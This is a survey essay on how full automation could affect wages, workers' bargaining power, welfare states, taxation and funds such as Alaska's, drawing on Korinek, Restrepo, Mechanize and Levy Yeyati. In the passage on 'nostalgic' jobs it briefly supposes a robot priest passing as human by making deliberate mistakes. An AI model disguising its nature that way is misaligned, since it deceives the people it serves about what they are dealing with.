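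The simplest way to fill these jobs is to raise the pay until enough people apply. A basic income would help, because nobody would have to take a nasty job to eat, so employers would have to improve the job or pay more. As Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, high wages also give firms a reason to automate, so inventors would turn first to the jobs people most dislike. The main objection is that if the basic income were small, the poorest people would clean the drains because they needed the money, and work would be compulsory for them alone. With a large basic income, the wage needed to attract anyone might be more than a hospital could pay. A very rich society could probably afford that wage, so the problem is worst in the years before machines have made everyone rich.

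Relying on goodwill instead of pay can exploit the people who do the work. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, uses the term "structural exploitation" for cases where an unconditional income is feasible only because some people choose to do necessary tasks that nearly everyone dislikes equally.

A rota would spread such tasks more evenly. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), every citizen serves in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45, and planners shorten the hours of unpopular trades until volunteers come forward. The French writer André Gorz proposed that each person work about 20,000 hours over a lifetime, or eight to thirteen years full-time, in return for a lifelong income. Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), wanted citizens to share dirty work at least in part, so that doing it would no longer mark people as a lower class.

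Rotas suit jobs that people can learn in a morning. A nurse who trained for three years and served for one would spend most of her turn learning, and her patients would be cared for by a beginner. As machines take over the simple tasks, the remaining ones may be mostly skilled, leaving little work that a rota could share. A rota would also be compulsory labour, even if everyone did an equal share.

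Fabre and Stanczyk think a just state may sometimes use conscription. This deals with the shortage of skill, because a government can draft the people who already have it. Stanczyk also holds that the state should not normally make income support depend on working, so he would let most people be idle while directing a few into urgent jobs.

The usual defence of taxation also provides an objection to drafting workers. Libertarians compare a tax on earnings to slavery, and defenders reply that taxpayers still decide whether to work, how much and at what. A drafted nurse can make none of these decisions. Drafting her because she trained as a nurse also gives students a reason to train as something else. Even G. A. Cohen, a socialist who applied demands of justice to individuals as well as institutions, thought people should be more than an "engine for the welfare of other people" when they choose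 a job.

Better pay on top of an adequate basic income seems the best of the three for most jobs, with a rota for unskilled unpleasant work and a draft only in an emergency. A draft also has a political drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if justice can require certain people to work, that may count against their right to strike. By then, nurses and electricians might be among the last people whose strikes would still have much effect.

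### Why a strike works

A strike hurts an employer who needs the work. Orders go unfilled, income stops, and replacing a whole workforce at once is slow and expensive, so it is often cheaper to concede something. Because both sides know this, the threat of a strike is often enough. Governments also depend on workers, since taxes come largely from people's work, and they collect more from a healthy and literate population. This gives them a selfish reason to provide schools and clinics, and to listen when a large part of the population threatens to stop working. If machines did the work, these reasons would disappear, though a government might still have less selfish ones.

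A basic income would not replace the power that workers have because employers need their labour. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a basic income could free employees from the arbitrary control of employers, because they could afford to leave. But leaving gives an employee influence over her employer only if he needs her work.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht calls the most pessimistic version of the argument the "thin veneer" view. It holds that democracy and the welfare state exist because workers could otherwise stop the economy or start a revolution, and that they will not outlast those threats. Automation and autonomous weapons weaken the threats of strike and revolution respectively. People could not bargain as customers either, because a state that provided their income could stop paying it, and the owners of the machines could do the consuming themselves. Leicht applies the same reasoning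 to proposals to give everyone a share of computing power, since a government could take that back as well.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a state that lives off AI with one that lives off oil. Economists speak of a "resource curse" because many countries with valuable minerals are badly governed. In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Drago explains that a government with oil money earns no return by investing in its people, so it tends not to, and those who control the revenue prosper while most others suffer. He thinks the exceptions arose mostly because citizens could credibly challenge the state, which automated repression could make impossible.

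Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence bit by bit as automation replaces their labour, without anyone seizing power. Nottingham, discussing their paper, treats the share of national income that goes to wages as a guide to how much influence people have. This guide is rough, because the engineers who run a power grid earn a tiny part of national income but could stop a country in an afternoon, while a much larger and better-paid profession might strike for months before the public cared. Influence may therefore become concentrated in a few trades before it disappears, and those trades might not use it to help everyone else.

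Leicht rejects the thin veneer view. He expects welfare states to keep working quite well at first, because laws and habits persist, and then to decay. He argues that redistribution works because most people have jobs, face similar risks and can imagine needing help. Once a small group owns everything that matters, its members may start to wonder why they support everyone else. He cites the American government's cuts to USAID, its foreign aid agency, as evidence that even small and useful payments are vulnerable. But the people who lost that aid were foreigners with no vote in American elections, so the case shows what can happen to people without political rights more than to people without jobs. Leicht would answer that votes may also lose much of their influence when voters have nothing else to bargain with.

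### Mechanize's reply

Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize think the danger is small, at least for citizens of rich democracies. They point out that public social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. As countries grow richer, they spend more on the old, the disabled and parents of young children. Full automation would make countries far richer still. The founders calculate that if output were ten times higher and tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

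One worry is that the rich would block redistribution. Barnett and colleagues reply that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and that the rich would have abolished progressive income tax long ago if they could. They add that the wealthy would prefer small welfare programmes, yet these are among the largest items in government budgets.

The growth of spending on people who cannot work is the best evidence against the thin veneer view. Governments pay pensioners even though pensioners have no labour to withhold. But pensioners have votes and working children, and nearly every worker expects to become a pensioner. They do well in countries that still need workers, so their case can't show how a government would treat a population it did not need at all. The whole trend has the same problem, because social spending rose in a century when countries grew richer and workers also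 had the power to strike. A graph of total spending can't separate the two causes. In Mechanize's favour, Leicht does find that spending kept rising even after armies became smaller and more technical, although that should have made governments less afraid of their citizens.

The argument about the rich has a similar weakness. Rich people have not got their way so far, but this has been in societies where everyone else's labour mattered to them. Campaign donations are also only one way to influence a government. Owners can lobby officials or move their capital abroad, and a threat to move it could be much more effective coming from the owners of the machines that produced nearly everything than from a rich person now.

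The founders also rely on their comparison with Qatar, whose citizens can retire at 50 and get a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. Drago objects that they have picked one success among many oil states where most people did badly. The migrants who do most of Qatar's work cannot claim most of its welfare benefits, so their labour has given them little power, while citizens live very well and hardly need to work. This counts against the idea that influence always follows labour. To have influence, workers also need the right to organise and employers who can't easily send them home.

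The example of Qatar therefore supports Mechanize's case on comfort, since it shows that a state can support people whose labour it does not need. It gives less support on security, because Qatar is a monarchy, and citizens whose income depends on a ruler's revenue have few ways to demand it if he changes his mind. The comparison also leaves open who would count as a citizen. If Americans owned the machines, no American welfare scheme would cover a Bangladeshi garment worker who lost their job, and Leicht notes that existing institutions have no way to share the proceeds across borders.

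Barnett himself wrote, in an earlier article that Drago quotes, that people might eventually lose their wealth "through expropriation or through violent revolution", and that AI might then turn out bad for human welfare. The founders base their optimism on investments and government transfers, which both depend on a government that keeps its promises.

### Bargaining before the leverage goes

If people can secure rights only while others need their labour, the speed of automation matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs eight years to write a guaranteed share of machine income into law and get it working, and that the power of a general strike declines evenly from full strength to nothing over the course of the shift. If the shift takes twenty years, workers still have 60 per cent of that power when the guarantee takes effect. If it takes four, they lose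 all of it four years before the guarantee takes effect.

The sum assumes that workers use the time, and a slow shift could make that less likely. Translators might lose their bargaining power first, then programmers, then accountants. At each stage, most voters would still have jobs and be paying to support those who did not, and might well prefer lower taxes. A fast shift would put millions of people in the same position at once, while they still had unions and a fresh memory of supporting themselves. Leicht's view that institutions would cope well at first fits this possibility.

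But a fast shift allows only one attempt at a settlement. If that settlement gave people too little or was too easy to repeal, nobody would have the leverage to reopen it. Leicht adds that the damage would appear slowly, so a government might discover the failure too late to repair it. A slow shift lets people correct mistakes while employers still need their labour, and this seems to me the stronger consideration.

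Leicht would slow automation when it outruns institutions' ability to adapt, for instance by keeping people in the loop where they improve the result. He would not try to stop AI research, because he thinks that would fail politically and give up large gains. He puts more effort into building institutions faster, and warns companies like Mechanize that if they get too far ahead of the public, it may halt their project. Drago also wants to change what companies build. He favours AI tools that help people compete, including personal models that learn from an individual's own knowledge and work only for that person. His company, Workshop Labs, makes such models, so he has a commercial interest in them. Whichever tools are best, he argues, companies have most reason to build for ordinary people while those people still have money to spend, and that reason weakens as they lose their jobs.

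A country could also use the time to spread ownership of the machines, so that people have property as well as a promise of benefits. Governments can confiscate property, but that is usually harder than cutting benefits, especially when most voters own property. Leicht thinks a good arrangement would have to be durable, at least partly global, and able to keep most people making valuable contributions. He knows of no proposal that achieves any of these. Without such an arrangement, a slower shift would only delay the loss of leverage.

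## What economic models say about income under full automation

Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize expect wages to collapse while most people grow richer. An economic model can show under what conditions both could happen. It can also show what would happen to wages if machines did everything, given assumptions that a reader can inspect and reject, but it cannot show that machines ever will.

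### Why the cost of a machine caps a wage

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a list of tasks. A parcel company, for example, has to plan routes, load vans, drive and answer complaints, and it gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Machines usually take over tasks one at a time, so a worker's income depends on which tasks remain for people and what those tasks pay.

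Suppose, in an invented example, that a route planner earns $20 an hour and software starts to do an hour's worth of her planning for $8, including chips, electricity and upkeep. The company will keep her only if she accepts $8 or less. She can earn more as a driver, at $18 an hour, because a self-driving van still costs $30 for an hour's worth of driving. A few years later the van costs $12, and no company will pay a driver more than that. She can keep switching jobs as long as there is some task that machines do badly or expensively. Once machines can do every task she can do, the most she can earn per hour is what a machine costs for an hour's worth of the task that is most expensive to automate, and that limit falls as machines get cheaper.

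Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labour economically redundant when machines do every job for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. They calculate that if replacing a worker cost $1 billion at first and that cost halved every two years, it would fall to $1,000, their figure for her subsistence, in about forty years. A lower wage does not necessarily make her poorer, because the machines also make food and clothes cheaper. She becomes poorer if her wage falls faster than the price of what she needs, which Korinek and Juelfs think is likely if machines keep getting better than people at turning energy and raw materials into goods.

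Korinek and Juelfs accept that a low enough wage will always create jobs, so their argument doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. Their concern is that the jobs might not pay enough to live on. Some economists object that people would still have a comparative advantage, just as a country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still gain by specialising in what it does least badly. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory takes a country's workers as given, whether or not their wages cover the cost of living. They cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers with the horses that tractors replaced. Horses could presumably still do some useful work, but it was no longer worth enough to cover the cost of feeding them.

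### When wages rise for ever and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, include this ceiling in a model of a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures takes very little, while walking over rough ground, which people find easy, takes a lot. In the model, computing power grows exponentially, so machines can do harder tasks each year. Tasks are also complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for less of another, just as extra engines on a car are a poor substitute for missing wheels.

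Automation raises output, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable and pushes wages up. It also moves displaced workers into those tasks, which pushes wages down. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second is stronger later. In one illustration, with ten units of machinery for each unit of labour and tasks that depend heavily on each other, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

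In this model, wages finish falling before machines can do every task. If K is the amount of machinery, L the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, labour stays scarce only while K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). With ten units of machinery per unit of labour, that stops being true once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks. There are then too many workers for the remaining human tasks, so some do tasks that machines can also do, at the rate a machine earns. Since any worker could replace any other, everyone's wage falls to that rate.

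Investment can prevent wages from collapsing by raising the amount of capital per worker. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If households save enough, and firms build enough machines to do each newly automated task, workers stay scarce in the remaining tasks. If automation outpaces investment, wages collapse even though some tasks still need people.

If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, the path of wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. Korinek and Suh's formulas, with the settings they use in their simulations, imply that wages rise for ever if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. Wages rise fastest when it shrinks by 9 per cent a year, and they collapse and stay down if it shrinks by more than 18 per cent. If human tasks do have a limit, as the finite computing power of the brain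 suggests, machines eventually reach it, and wages then collapse however much anyone invests. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Grow roughly in line with output, about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
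| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Under the paper's settings, the simulated wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Output growth meanwhile settles at 18 per cent a year, but none of that growth raises the wage.

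Two extensions to the model change its long-run wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even if there are always tasks that only people can do. With the same settings, the final wage is 0.14. If machines also do research, technology improves fast enough to raise the wage even of a worker whom machines can fully replace. Korinek and Suh think both effects are plausible but do not combine them in one model, so they leave open whether wages would rise or fall long after full automation.

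A government could also hold automation back. In the twenty-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would let machines advance freely until about year 14, then hold them to a steady pace so that they never take over every task. Wages would keep growing. Little output would be lost at first, but eventually the country would give up almost everything it could have produced. Letting automation continue and paying workers out of the extra output would give up far less, if someone could be relied on to make the payments.

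Nobody in this model needs such payments, because a single household supplies all the labour and owns all the machines. Its income soars even as its wage collapses. The model therefore supports both halves of Mechanize's forecast for people who own enough machinery, but it leaves out everyone who owns none. When Korinek and Suh let skills vary among workers, wages may rise for an ever smaller group at the top while the majority's wages fall to the machine rate.

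### What people would earn once AI can do every task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any task if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as is probably true of energy, food, logistics and science. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, as might be true of crafts, hospitality and live performance. In his model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, because any kind left entirely to people could not keep growing and would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where it is worth too little to justify using computing power on it.

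Under full automation, output approaches A × (Q + H), where Q is the computing power of all machines, H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and A is the output per unit of computing power. A worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replicate her work. Her wage does not fall to zero, because that computing power always has other uses. But H is fixed and Q keeps growing, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, shrinks towards zero.

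Restrepo's own figures suggest that this would take a vast expansion of computing power. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and that today's machines perform 10^21 in total. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the machines' capacity. But a program may need much less computation than a brain to write a contract, in which case the labour share would fall sooner and the lawyer's wage would end up lower.

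His most surprising result is that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and be better off, so employers have to match what they would earn there. However, the proof compares the AI economy with one that has no computing power at all, so it does not rule out workers losing the part of today's wages that comes from using existing machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, the final wage of 0.5 equals the wage when nothing is automated, but it is far below the starting wage.

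The zone would also have to compete with the machines to buy land and energy. Restrepo agrees that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, but he expects AI to expand their supply. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the pessimistic case with a standard formula in which doubling both workers and machinery may less than double output. Suppose the economy had a thousand times as many workers, nearly all of them artificial, and a thousand times as much machinery, but produced only 500 times as much. Each worker would add half as much as before, and the wage would halve unless better technology made up the difference. On either view, people who own land or machines do well, while everyone else depends on technology improving faster than resources run short.

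Restrepo describes two paths to full automation. If computing power is the main constraint, firms wait to automate a task, even one AI can already do, until there are enough chips to make it worthwhile. Workers then leave the task gradually, and total wages rise throughout, although some groups' wages fall temporarily. If AI's abilities are the main constraint, firms have spare chips and automate each task as soon as AI can do it, so wages change in jumps. People with skills that AI still lacks may earn large premiums, which vanish at once when AI masters the last of their tasks. Restrepo suggests that governments help workers share the risk of such sudden losses. The actual path could mix the two, with plentiful chips for some tasks and a shortage for others.

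### Jobs kept because a person does them

All these models allow an exception for jobs in which people prefer humans to machines. Korinek and Juelfs call these jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Such jobs survive only if people can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine does better, and have enough income to pay for that preference. A robot priest that understood people better than any human priest might pass for human, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes. Preferring human judges might come to look cruel if machines were fairer.

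The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he notes that about 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because food became cheap and people spent more on other things. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes. If AI makes goods cheap, he expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality and craft, where the person providing the service is part of what the customer wants. Together these fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas points to Starbucks, which tried running its cafés with fewer staff and more machines, decided that this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

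He supports this with experiments. In one, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that the experimenters would bar some others, chosen at random, from having it. In another, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent but that of an AI-made one by only 21 per cent. These results are good evidence that people like exclusive things and that AI makes things feel less exclusive, but they reveal little about whether a patient would choose a human nurse over a better machine. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from superior AI treatment because it lacked "the human touch". Live music is a stronger example of people preferring humans. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* observes that American bars still pay bad bands to play, although anyone can listen to Johnny Cash recordings instead.

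Human services could support people even with only a small share of spending. If output rose tenfold and the labour share fell from two-thirds to one-fifteenth, total wages would be the same as now.

In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell objected that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend almost nothing on performers, presumably because inventors kept offering them new things to buy. So what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy later. Imas's claim is narrower than his examples suggest. He accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. He also warns that poor countries, which depend on making goods for rich ones, may fare much worse.

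The condition about income matters most. If a few owners received nearly all the income from machines, they could use only a limited number of human services, such as piano lessons, and millions of displaced workers would compete to provide them. Demand for these services would probably support far more people if machine income were widely spread, so the future Imas describes depends on redistribution even though it is also an alternative to it.

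Some people may want to keep a job even if no customer cares who does it. Korinek and Juelfs ask how a government that gave everyone's wellbeing equal weight would share out work as machines improved. It would first let the least productive and least satisfied workers stop working, because their work adds little and they value their free time as much as anyone. Many welfare systems do the opposite by making low-paid people work for their benefits. But in their model, people who get enough structure or company from their work should carry on, even if they produce nothing of value.

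Such a job would in effect be a hobby, with the income coming from elsewhere. It could give people routine and companions, but not the knowledge that someone needs their work. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for subsidising work if it benefits others, for instance by keeping society stable, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. They expect that society could eventually find better ways to provide these benefits.

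### Paying everyone from what machines produce

If wages no longer support people, they will need income from taxes or from ownership. Mechanize's figure of more than $150,000 a year in payments to every American adult assumes that output rises tenfold and that tax revenue rises in proportion. With roughly 270 million adults, the payments would total about $40 trillion a year. That is 13 per cent of the $310 trillion that the country would then produce, up from about $31 trillion now.

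Tax revenue is the tighter limit. The federal government collected $3.32 trillion in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). That suggests about $5.6 trillion for the whole year, and $56 trillion in an economy ten times as large. The payments would use up nearly three-quarters of this, leaving about $15 trillion, well over twice what the government collects today. So the founders' arithmetic is right if revenue keeps pace with output.

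It might not, because most of the money now comes from wages. Income and payroll taxes made up 85 per cent of the $3.32 trillion, and two-thirds of the total was tax withheld at source, mostly by employers. If wages and this withheld tax disappeared and all other revenue rose tenfold, the government would collect about $18 trillion, enough to give each adult $68,000 if it spent nothing on anything else.

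That estimate is too gloomy, because the income would go to the owners of machines instead of vanishing. If wages are two-thirds of national income today and nothing afterwards, then income from capital in a tenfold economy would be about thirty times its present level. Taxing it as heavily as wages would bring back all the missing revenue. However, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, tax labour significantly more than capital. Mechanize's figure therefore requires both growth and a change in who pays tax.

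The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes such a change (ITIF 2026). It doubts that AI will reduce the labour share, and it warns that heavier taxes on capital would slow investment and research while China presses ahead. Korinek and Suh's model lends this objection some support in the years before full automation, when wages depend on investment keeping pace with automation. The objection is much weaker after full automation, because few people would live on wages.

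A tax on consumption avoids part of the problem, since owners don't pay it on income they reinvest in new machines. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest it as a main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. They expect it to fall short later if AI systems use up a growing share of what the economy produces. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems, which they compare to harvesting because taking more now leaves less to grow. The right rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future.

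People might need the payments about a decade before the country was rich enough to make them generous. The same 13 per cent of today's output would give each adult only about $15,000. At the 18 per cent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, output takes about thirteen years to rise tenfold, whereas in their fastest scenario wages collapse after three. Trials can show how people respond to smaller payments, but they are funded by an economy in which other people still work.

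### Owning a share of the machines

People could instead receive income from capital they own. Barnett and colleagues note that most families already have some retirement savings or property, and expect even small holdings to be enough for a comfortable life. A clear advantage of ownership is that it pays more just when work pays less. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative settings, capital earns about 6 per cent a year after depreciation at the start and 40 per cent once labour stops being scarce. Any model in which machines replace workers tends to shift income towards capital. Families without savings or property would gain nothing, so a government that wanted to use ownership to protect everyone would have to buy or build up capital on their behalf.

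Alaska has done this on a small scale. Since 1977 it has put part of its oil income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money and helps to pay a yearly dividend to residents. The fund was worth $86.3 billion in February (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review*, 2026). The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including a $200 energy payment (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Sabbatini (2026) reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that more than 600,000 people will get it, and that lawmakers could afford the extra $200 because the Iran war had pushed up oil prices.

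The fund could pay more than it does. Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put the cost of that year's payment at $685.3 million, which implies about 685,000 recipients and about $126,000 in the fund for each of them. By law the state can draw 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, or about $6,300 per recipient at the current value. Most of the draw goes to public services. The draw now supplies more than 60 per cent of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund's First 50 Years* (2026).

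Lawmakers also decide the amount each year. For 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), but the legislature chose $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation. The Juneau Empire reports that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. Alaskans own the fund in common, but their income from it is about as open to cuts as a welfare benefit and competes with schools and hospitals for funding. A national fund would face the same competition if revenue from wage taxes disappeared, because the government would need the fund's returns for everything else.

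A national fund would also have to be very large. To pay every American adult $15,000 a year at a 5 per cent draw, it would need $300,000 per adult, or about $81 trillion, more than two and a half times what the country produces in a year. Higher returns under full automation would make the required fund much smaller. At the simulated return of 40 per cent, a stake the size of Alaska's would earn about $50,000 a year. But the government would have to own the capital before its price reflected those returns, and the founders of Mechanize want full automation as soon as possible.

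Taxes and ownership therefore suit different stages. A tax needs no capital in advance and can fund payments to people who own nothing from the first year, but its revenue depends on governments learning to tax machine income in time. A fund can start small while wages still pay for it, and it gains value if automation goes faster than expected. Shares in people's own names would be harder to cut than Alaska's dividend, but a family could sell them to pay the rent before its wages collapsed, so they might need a rule against early sale.

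## What economic models say about a fast or a slow shift

Even if a country planned to pay everyone from what machines produce, it would still have to get through the years in which some people had lost their jobs and most had not. Korinek and Suh's simulations are of little help in understanding those years, because the simulated workers move to a new task the moment a machine takes the old one. Other economists assume that moving takes time. They hold the eventual amount of automation fixed, vary how soon it arrives, and calculate what people lose during the transition.

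### The queue for new jobs

The economist Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, supposes that machines will eventually take over 35 per cent of the work people do, and that firms have already gone a tenth of the way. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow while few firms use the technology, fastest when it is half complete, and slow again as the last firms join. If *a* is the fraction of the way that firms have gone and κ is the speed, *a* grows at a rate of κ × *a* × (1 − *a*) a year. That rate is highest when *a* is one-half, where it equals κ/4. Multiplying it by 35 per cent gives the share of the workforce losing their jobs at the worst point:

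peak displacement = 0.35 × κ / 4

At an adoption speed of 0.30, job losses peak at 2.625 per cent of the workforce a year, and at a speed of 1 they peak at 8.75 per cent. In a country with 100 million workers, that is about 2.6 million people a year against 8.75 million. At either speed, 31.5 million people eventually lose their jobs, but going from 10 to 90 per cent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years at the slower speed and 4.4 years at the faster one.

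Levy Yeyati assumes that at most 2.625 per cent of the workforce can move into new jobs each year, a limit equal to the peak rate of job losses on the slower path. On the faster path, job losses exceed this limit for about the first four and a half years. In that time about 28.6 million people lose their jobs and at most 12.1 million find new ones, so more than 16 million are still waiting for work or have given up.

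Workers take longer to retrain and find a job when more people are waiting. If *U* people are waiting and capacity is *Z*, the number who find new work each year is *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26*U*/*Z*)). The 1.26 comes from records of an American federal training scheme and implies that a worker who faces no queue takes between nine and ten months on average to retrain and start a job. In the country of 100 million workers, the average is about a year with one million people waiting and nearly four years with ten million, because a country can't add instructors, course places and advisers as quickly as employers can lay people off.

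While displaced workers wait to retrain, they occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, typically through disability benefit in middle age or a pension later on. They take it when it looks better than waiting. Waiting is less attractive when the queue is longer, and when many workers finish retraining at once, because they push down wages in the jobs they enter. On the slower path, 8 per cent of displaced workers (about 2.5 million people) leave for good, compared with 26 per cent (about 8.2 million) on the faster path, although automation eliminates the same number of jobs on both.

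The 8 per cent is an input, because Levy Yeyati tuned the model so that the slower path would match an American survey from January 2024. In that survey, about 4 per cent of displaced workers under 35 and about 18 per cent of those aged 55 or over had left the labour force. The 26 per cent depends on how strongly people react when their prospects get worse. He based that on research on the long-term unemployed after 2007, which found that ten more weeks of benefits cut the share giving up each month by half a percentage point, from 9.3 per cent. He is extrapolating from a few weeks of extra benefits to years of queueing. The faster path would surely make more people give up, but the tripling is a rough estimate.

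### How large the gain has to be

The faster path also delivers the benefits sooner. Before discounting, a country gains the equivalent of about six extra years of the full rise in productivity. Levy Yeyati calculates that this gain outweighs the extra losses only if full adoption makes labour at least 7.2 per cent more productive, judged by welfare, or 12.0 per cent, judged by output. These are one-off rises in the level of productivity, not yearly growth rates.

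The two thresholds differ in how they treat someone who stops working. The output threshold counts everything she would have earned as a loss to the country, while the welfare threshold offsets 58 per cent of that with the value of her free time. The 58 per cent comes from an experiment in which job applicants chose between offers with different pay and hours. Of the 12.0 points, 8.1 come from people leaving work and 3.8 from time spent retraining and searching. Valuing free time cuts the 8.1 to about 3.4 but leaves the 3.8 unchanged.

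Under both thresholds, a dollar that a displaced cashier loses counts the same as a dollar that a shareholder gains, so anyone who cares more about the cashier should want a larger gain before accepting the faster path.

Levy Yeyati compares the thresholds with two scenarios from the OECD. In the lower one, AI adds 0.4 per cent a year to productivity for ten years, or 4.1 per cent in all. In the upper one, it adds 0.9 per cent a year, or 9.4 per cent in all. An estimate based on the hours workers report saving with AI gives only 1.4 per cent. At the standard capacity, only the upper OECD scenario passes the welfare test, and none of the three passes the output test. But the OECD scenarios date from 2024, when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

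The thresholds also imply how much cheaper than people the machines would have to be. In the model, wages are 60 per cent of output, and the work still to be automated is 31.5 per cent of all labour, so employers spend about 19 per cent of output on it. To raise productivity by 7.2 per cent, machines would have to do that work for about 38 per cent less than people, counting the cost of installing them and reorganising around them. A 12.0 per cent rise would require a saving of nearly two-thirds. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, put the saving from industrial robots at about 30 per cent, which is too small for either threshold. Software that drafts a contract for a few dollars would probably save enough to meet both. The case for speed is therefore stronger for work that AI does almost free than for work that it does only slightly more cheaply than people.

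The size of the queue system matters too, as Levy Yeyati's results for different capacities show.

| Capacity (share of workforce placed each year) | Gain needed, judged by welfare | Gain needed, judged by output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again in the last rows because a country with very little capacity loses many workers even on the slower path, so the faster path adds fewer losses. With a capacity of 1.31 per cent, 24 per cent of displaced workers leave on the slower path and 45 per cent on the faster one. The lower thresholds in those rows do not mean that workers fare better.

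Preparation can partly substitute for a slower shift, and most of the benefit comes from having the capacity ready when the job losses begin. If the country doubled its capacity before the jobs went, the gain needed would fall by more than half, to 3.4 per cent. If capacity started at the standard level and grew by 5 per cent a year during the shift, the gain needed would fall only to 6.5 per cent.

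The welfare threshold also depends heavily on how much of the work machines eventually take and how free time is valued. It falls to 3.8 per cent if machines take 25 per cent of the work and rises to 9.9 per cent if they take 45 per cent. It is 9.5 per cent if free time is valued at 30 per cent of the lost wage, and 6.1 per cent if it is valued at 72 per cent. The threshold stayed between 7.1 and 8.0 per cent when Levy Yeyati tried other formulas for the queue and other assumptions about how easily the remaining occupations absorb newcomers. Shortening the shift further, from 4.4 years to 2.2, would need a gain of 11.0 per cent judged by welfare and 17.5 per cent judged by output.

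The model's weakest number is capacity, which, as Levy Yeyati says, nobody has measured. For the United States, 2.625 per cent of the workforce is about 4.5 million people a year, while the federal scheme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people find new work without formal training, so true capacity must be far above the scheme's, but the model can't show how far. Without a measure of capacity, a government could not tell whether a given speed was safe.

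### When jobs go all at once

Levy Yeyati's curve is smooth, so a government watching it could see the peak coming. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, shows how employment could instead drop without warning even while AI improves steadily.

The paper separates competence, which is how well a worker or an AI system does tasks, from coordination, which is how well output per worker holds up as a team grows. By combining their strengths, people can outperform an AI system that is more competent than the average person. For example, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing rates only 1.8 on her own, because the weaker skill holds back the whole product. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and rates 5. But teams can't grow for ever, because people spend more and more time keeping each other informed.

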